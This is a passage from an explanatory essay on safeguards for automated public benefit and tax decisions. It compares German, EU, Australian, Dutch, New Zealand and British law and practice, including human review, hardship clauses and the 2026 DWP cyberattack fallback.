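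A second source of data can be cheaper than a second program, which costs nearly as much as the first and has to be updated whenever the law changes. HMRC now checks payroll records before it opens an enquiry and has added sea and rail crossings to its flight data. It has also excluded Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland from the checks. Some people in Northern Ireland had flown out and come home through Ireland over the land border, so the records wrongly suggested they had never returned.

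### Staff who can still do the work

New Zealand's welfare ministry, MSD, estimates in its *Regulatory Impact Statement*, a paper for ministers on automated welfare decisions, that granting the Winter Energy Payment by hand would occupy about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks. A government is unlikely to keep that many people in reserve for this work. The estimate assumes more than 900,000 recipients, or about 12 minutes for each.

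The agency could afford a smaller group. Twelve people could decide a random 2% of cases by hand in the same eight weeks and compare their results with the software's. They would check about 18,000 cases, enough to be almost certain of encountering a fault that affects one case in a thousand, and they would stay in practice. They couldn't replace 600 people, but they could find a fault and train others while the agency kept paying earlier amounts.

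German tax law lets tax offices use risk-management software to choose which returns an official examines, but the system must also send a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns to officials for a full check.

### Germany's section 35a

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

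German lawyers distinguish two kinds of freedom that officials have in applying rules. An official has discretion when a rule's conditions are met and she may still choose what to do, for example whether to close a restaurant that has broken hygiene rules. She has a margin of assessment when the law leaves it to her to judge whether a condition is met, and courts review that judgment only to a limited extent. Marking an examination is the usual example.

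A vague word doesn't normally create a margin of assessment, because German courts generally treat a term such as "reasonable" as having one correct meaning in each case, which they can review in full. The second condition would therefore not necessarily stop a language model from deciding whether an expense was reasonable, if a law permitted it. The drafters had older software in mind, which couldn't make that kind of judgment.

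The second condition would not have prevented Michigan's false fraud findings either, since whether a claimant lied on purpose is a question of fact. The first condition would help more, because someone would have to ask the legislature, or an authority with power to make regulations, before an agency removed its officials from a procedure.

Section 35a also doesn't cover the agencies where automation matters most. Tax and social benefits have their own, looser procedural codes, which allow fully automated decisions where there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The provision for social benefits doesn't expressly exclude discretion. But both codes also have safeguards. If a taxpayer fills in a particular free-text field, an official has to look at the return. In social benefits, an authority that automates a decision must consider relevant facts a person has reported, even if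 the automated procedure would have missed them. A pensioner could use such a rule to explain that her heating grant was a one-time payment, and the agency could not lawfully ignore her.

The more people write in the free-text field, the more returns the tax office has to read. If everyone did, it would be back to reading every return.

### Solely automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a benefit. But a country's own law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable measures to protect people.

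Countries have used that exception differently. The Dutch implementing act gives a general exemption to automated decisions that an agency needs to meet a legal duty or carry out a public task, unless they rely on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Germany's section 35a allows automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them for that kind of decision. Both countries are rule-bound, so being rule-bound doesn't by itself determine how easily an agency can take human officials out of a procedure.

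The word "solely" is the weak point of Article 22. European data protection authorities have advised that a person who routinely approves the output without really influencing it doesn't count as human involvement. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. These readings make it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal reviewer, but someone still has to prove that the reviewer was nominal. HMRC, which works under British law, could point to a member of staff behind every suspension, although staff had almost nothing to check the travel data against.

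The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. A public body that uses such a system must assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it.

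As of December 2026, this duty doesn't yet apply. The original Act set a date of 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. The original Act also gave authorities until August 2030 to deal with systems they already had.

The duty will also leave out software that only executes rules written by people, because the Act doesn't treat it as AI. It would not cover Robodebt's averaging. It would cover the Dutch risk model, which was trained on earlier applications, but not the all-or-nothing rule that made the repayments so large. The new oversight duty is therefore least likely to cover the failures that best fit the worry about codified procedures.

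### What Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand changed

When Robodebt began, Australia's social security administration act already let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make social security decisions, and treated those decisions as the head's own. Legal permission to automate, the first condition in Germany's section 35a, therefore gave no protection, because a program used under a valid power could still apply the wrong formula.

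In 2023 the royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions that would give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025, when it was still only a proposal.

Two narrower reforms did become law. In October 2024, Australia replaced the tribunal whose rulings the department had ignored. The new tribunal has a guidance and appeals panel for cases that raise wider issues, and other members must take account of its guidance decisions. A department that loses a case still doesn't have to correct everyone else's, but it will find it harder to keep losing the same argument unnoticed. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies,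 must also state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with the help of software. These statements won't show whether the software was right.

The Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the allowances law in 2020, after the cabinet had rejected one in 2004. The department now calculates allowances in proportion to what parents have paid. In December 2022 the government also opened a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. In early 2024 it began consultation on a broader bill that would let agencies depart from a statute when applying it would be disproportionate in a way the legislature hadn't foreseen. The bill would also give citizens more opportunity to correct mistakes. It is only a proposal, so Dutch parents have more protection in the allowances system than in most others.

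New Zealand had a narrower legal power than Australia. Since July 2023, its social security act has authorised the ministry to automate the treatment of some child support payments if it follows an approved standard. The ministry acknowledged in its 2025 impact statement that it uses automation much more widely, including in some processes that involve discretionary decisions. Ministers could leave the law alone, end all automation that lacked clear legal authority, or create a broad power for all the ministry's work.

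The ministry recommended the broad power, with safeguards. Under its standard, clients should learn that software made a decision and have a visible way to challenge it. If the ministry can't remove an unintended bias, it must involve people substantially, so that the decision no longer counts as automated. The document is a recommendation to ministers, and only the 2023 power was in force when the ministry wrote it. Mandatory reviews, one of three processes the ministry identified as involving discretion, went ahead under separate legislation in March 2026.

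The ministry's paper notes that the effects of automation are hard to separate from the effects of the rules it applies. The reviews support this and show that only part of New Zealand's trouble came from design, since a clear power to automate would not have restored any pensioner's winter payment while the exemption was missing from the statute.

### Britain's cyberattack as a test of the fallback

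In late November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most benefits, took its online services down as a precaution. CBS News' *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline* (2026) quotes the department as confirming an attempt to gain unauthorised access to its systems.

This was an attack, not an AI decision error in which a program miscalculated a claim or accused someone of fraud. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the attack AI-enabled because of its speed and nature but did not describe how the attackers had used AI. The attack therefore doesn't count towards Britain's exposure as defined here. It does show what a large benefits system can do when people lose their usual means of access.

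The department separated payments from online access. In its statement of 27 November, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), it promised to pay regular benefits and pensions as normal. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) puts these payments at about 2.5 million a day and says 8.4 million people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, couldn't reach their online accounts. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks AI incidents, adds that some claimants reported missed or delayed payments and that the government moved 600 civil servants to telephone lines.

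Continuing payments was not enough for self-employed claimants, because their benefit depends on the earnings they report each month. According to a minister's written answer (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026), the department asked them to report at a jobcentre or had a case manager telephone them. This required offices and staff who knew which figures to ask for. An agency that had closed its offices after moving online would have had to set up such a system in a few days.

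People making new claims were less well protected. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, guidance from a British charity, explains that most claims could be backdated to the day someone first tried to claim, and that the department had promised not to penalise people for things the attack prevented. But under rules written before the attack, three disability benefits, including Personal Independence Payment, could not be backdated, so people claiming them would lose money if they were delayed. Disabled people could claim these benefits by telephone, and the charity advised anyone who couldn't get through to write down the time of the call and how long they had waited.

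Staff could handle only a small part of the work by phone. If each call took 15 minutes, 600 extra staff could answer about 18,000 calls a day, or one for every 470 people on Universal Credit. The fallback was workable because most claimants didn't need to call.

Universal Credit accounts were back online by 3 December, though Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that access might come and go at first. The same day, a minister said in reply to another question published by UK Parliament that the department had made no estimate of the cost. The outage lasted about a week for the largest benefit, and nobody yet knows how many payments went wrong.

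The department could keep paying because its software already held a decision for each existing claimant. That works after an attack on access, but after a faulty update it would repeat the fault. To protect against an error like the one in the heating grants, an agency has to keep the payment list from before the update and be able to return to it, even though some amounts will be out of date for a while.

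### Do exceptions bring back unequal treatment?

Most of these safeguards keep the rules uniform. Adding a second program, holding a payment run, or continuing a payment until someone has decided doesn't change the rule or its result. A staged rollout does treat people differently for a time, but an agency can choose the first group at random. Supporters of uniform rules can still object that each human route gives officials a new chance to treat people differently.

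A hardship clause does change the answer, but it favors people who are more likely to ask for an exception. Suppose a harsh rule takes an allowance from 1,000 families who all deserve relief. Of the 400 who know an adviser, half ask for an exception, while only a tenth of the other 600 do. If officials grant half of the requests, they help 100 families with an adviser and 30 without one. The clause raises a family's chance of relief from zero to 25% if it knows an adviser and to 5% if it doesn't.

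This is unequal, but abolishing the clause would achieve equality by making 130 families worse off. A better answer is to treat the exceptions as evidence about the rule. If officials have waived the same requirement for 130 families, the agency can search its files for the other 870 and give them the same relief without waiting for them to ask. Australia's department did the opposite when it accepted its tribunal defeats one at a time and kept averaging.

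Under the German constitution's guarantee of equality, an authority that has established a way of using its discretion must treat similar cases alike unless it has an objective reason to depart from its practice. A claimant can enforce this only if she can find out what the practice is, so officials have to record their reasons and the agency has to publish the pattern of its decisions.

Some hardship is not recorded in the files. If a mother missed a deadline because her child was in hospital, a search won't find the others in her position, and an official has to decide whether to believe her. Officials will judge such claims differently, as American asylum judges do. If they may depart from the rule only in the claimant's favour, the worst a strict official can do is apply the ordinary rule, though people who met the deadline despite similar trouble may resent the exceptions. Writing every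 recurring exception into the rule leaves officials with fewer of these cases and more time to check each one, for example by telephoning the hospital.
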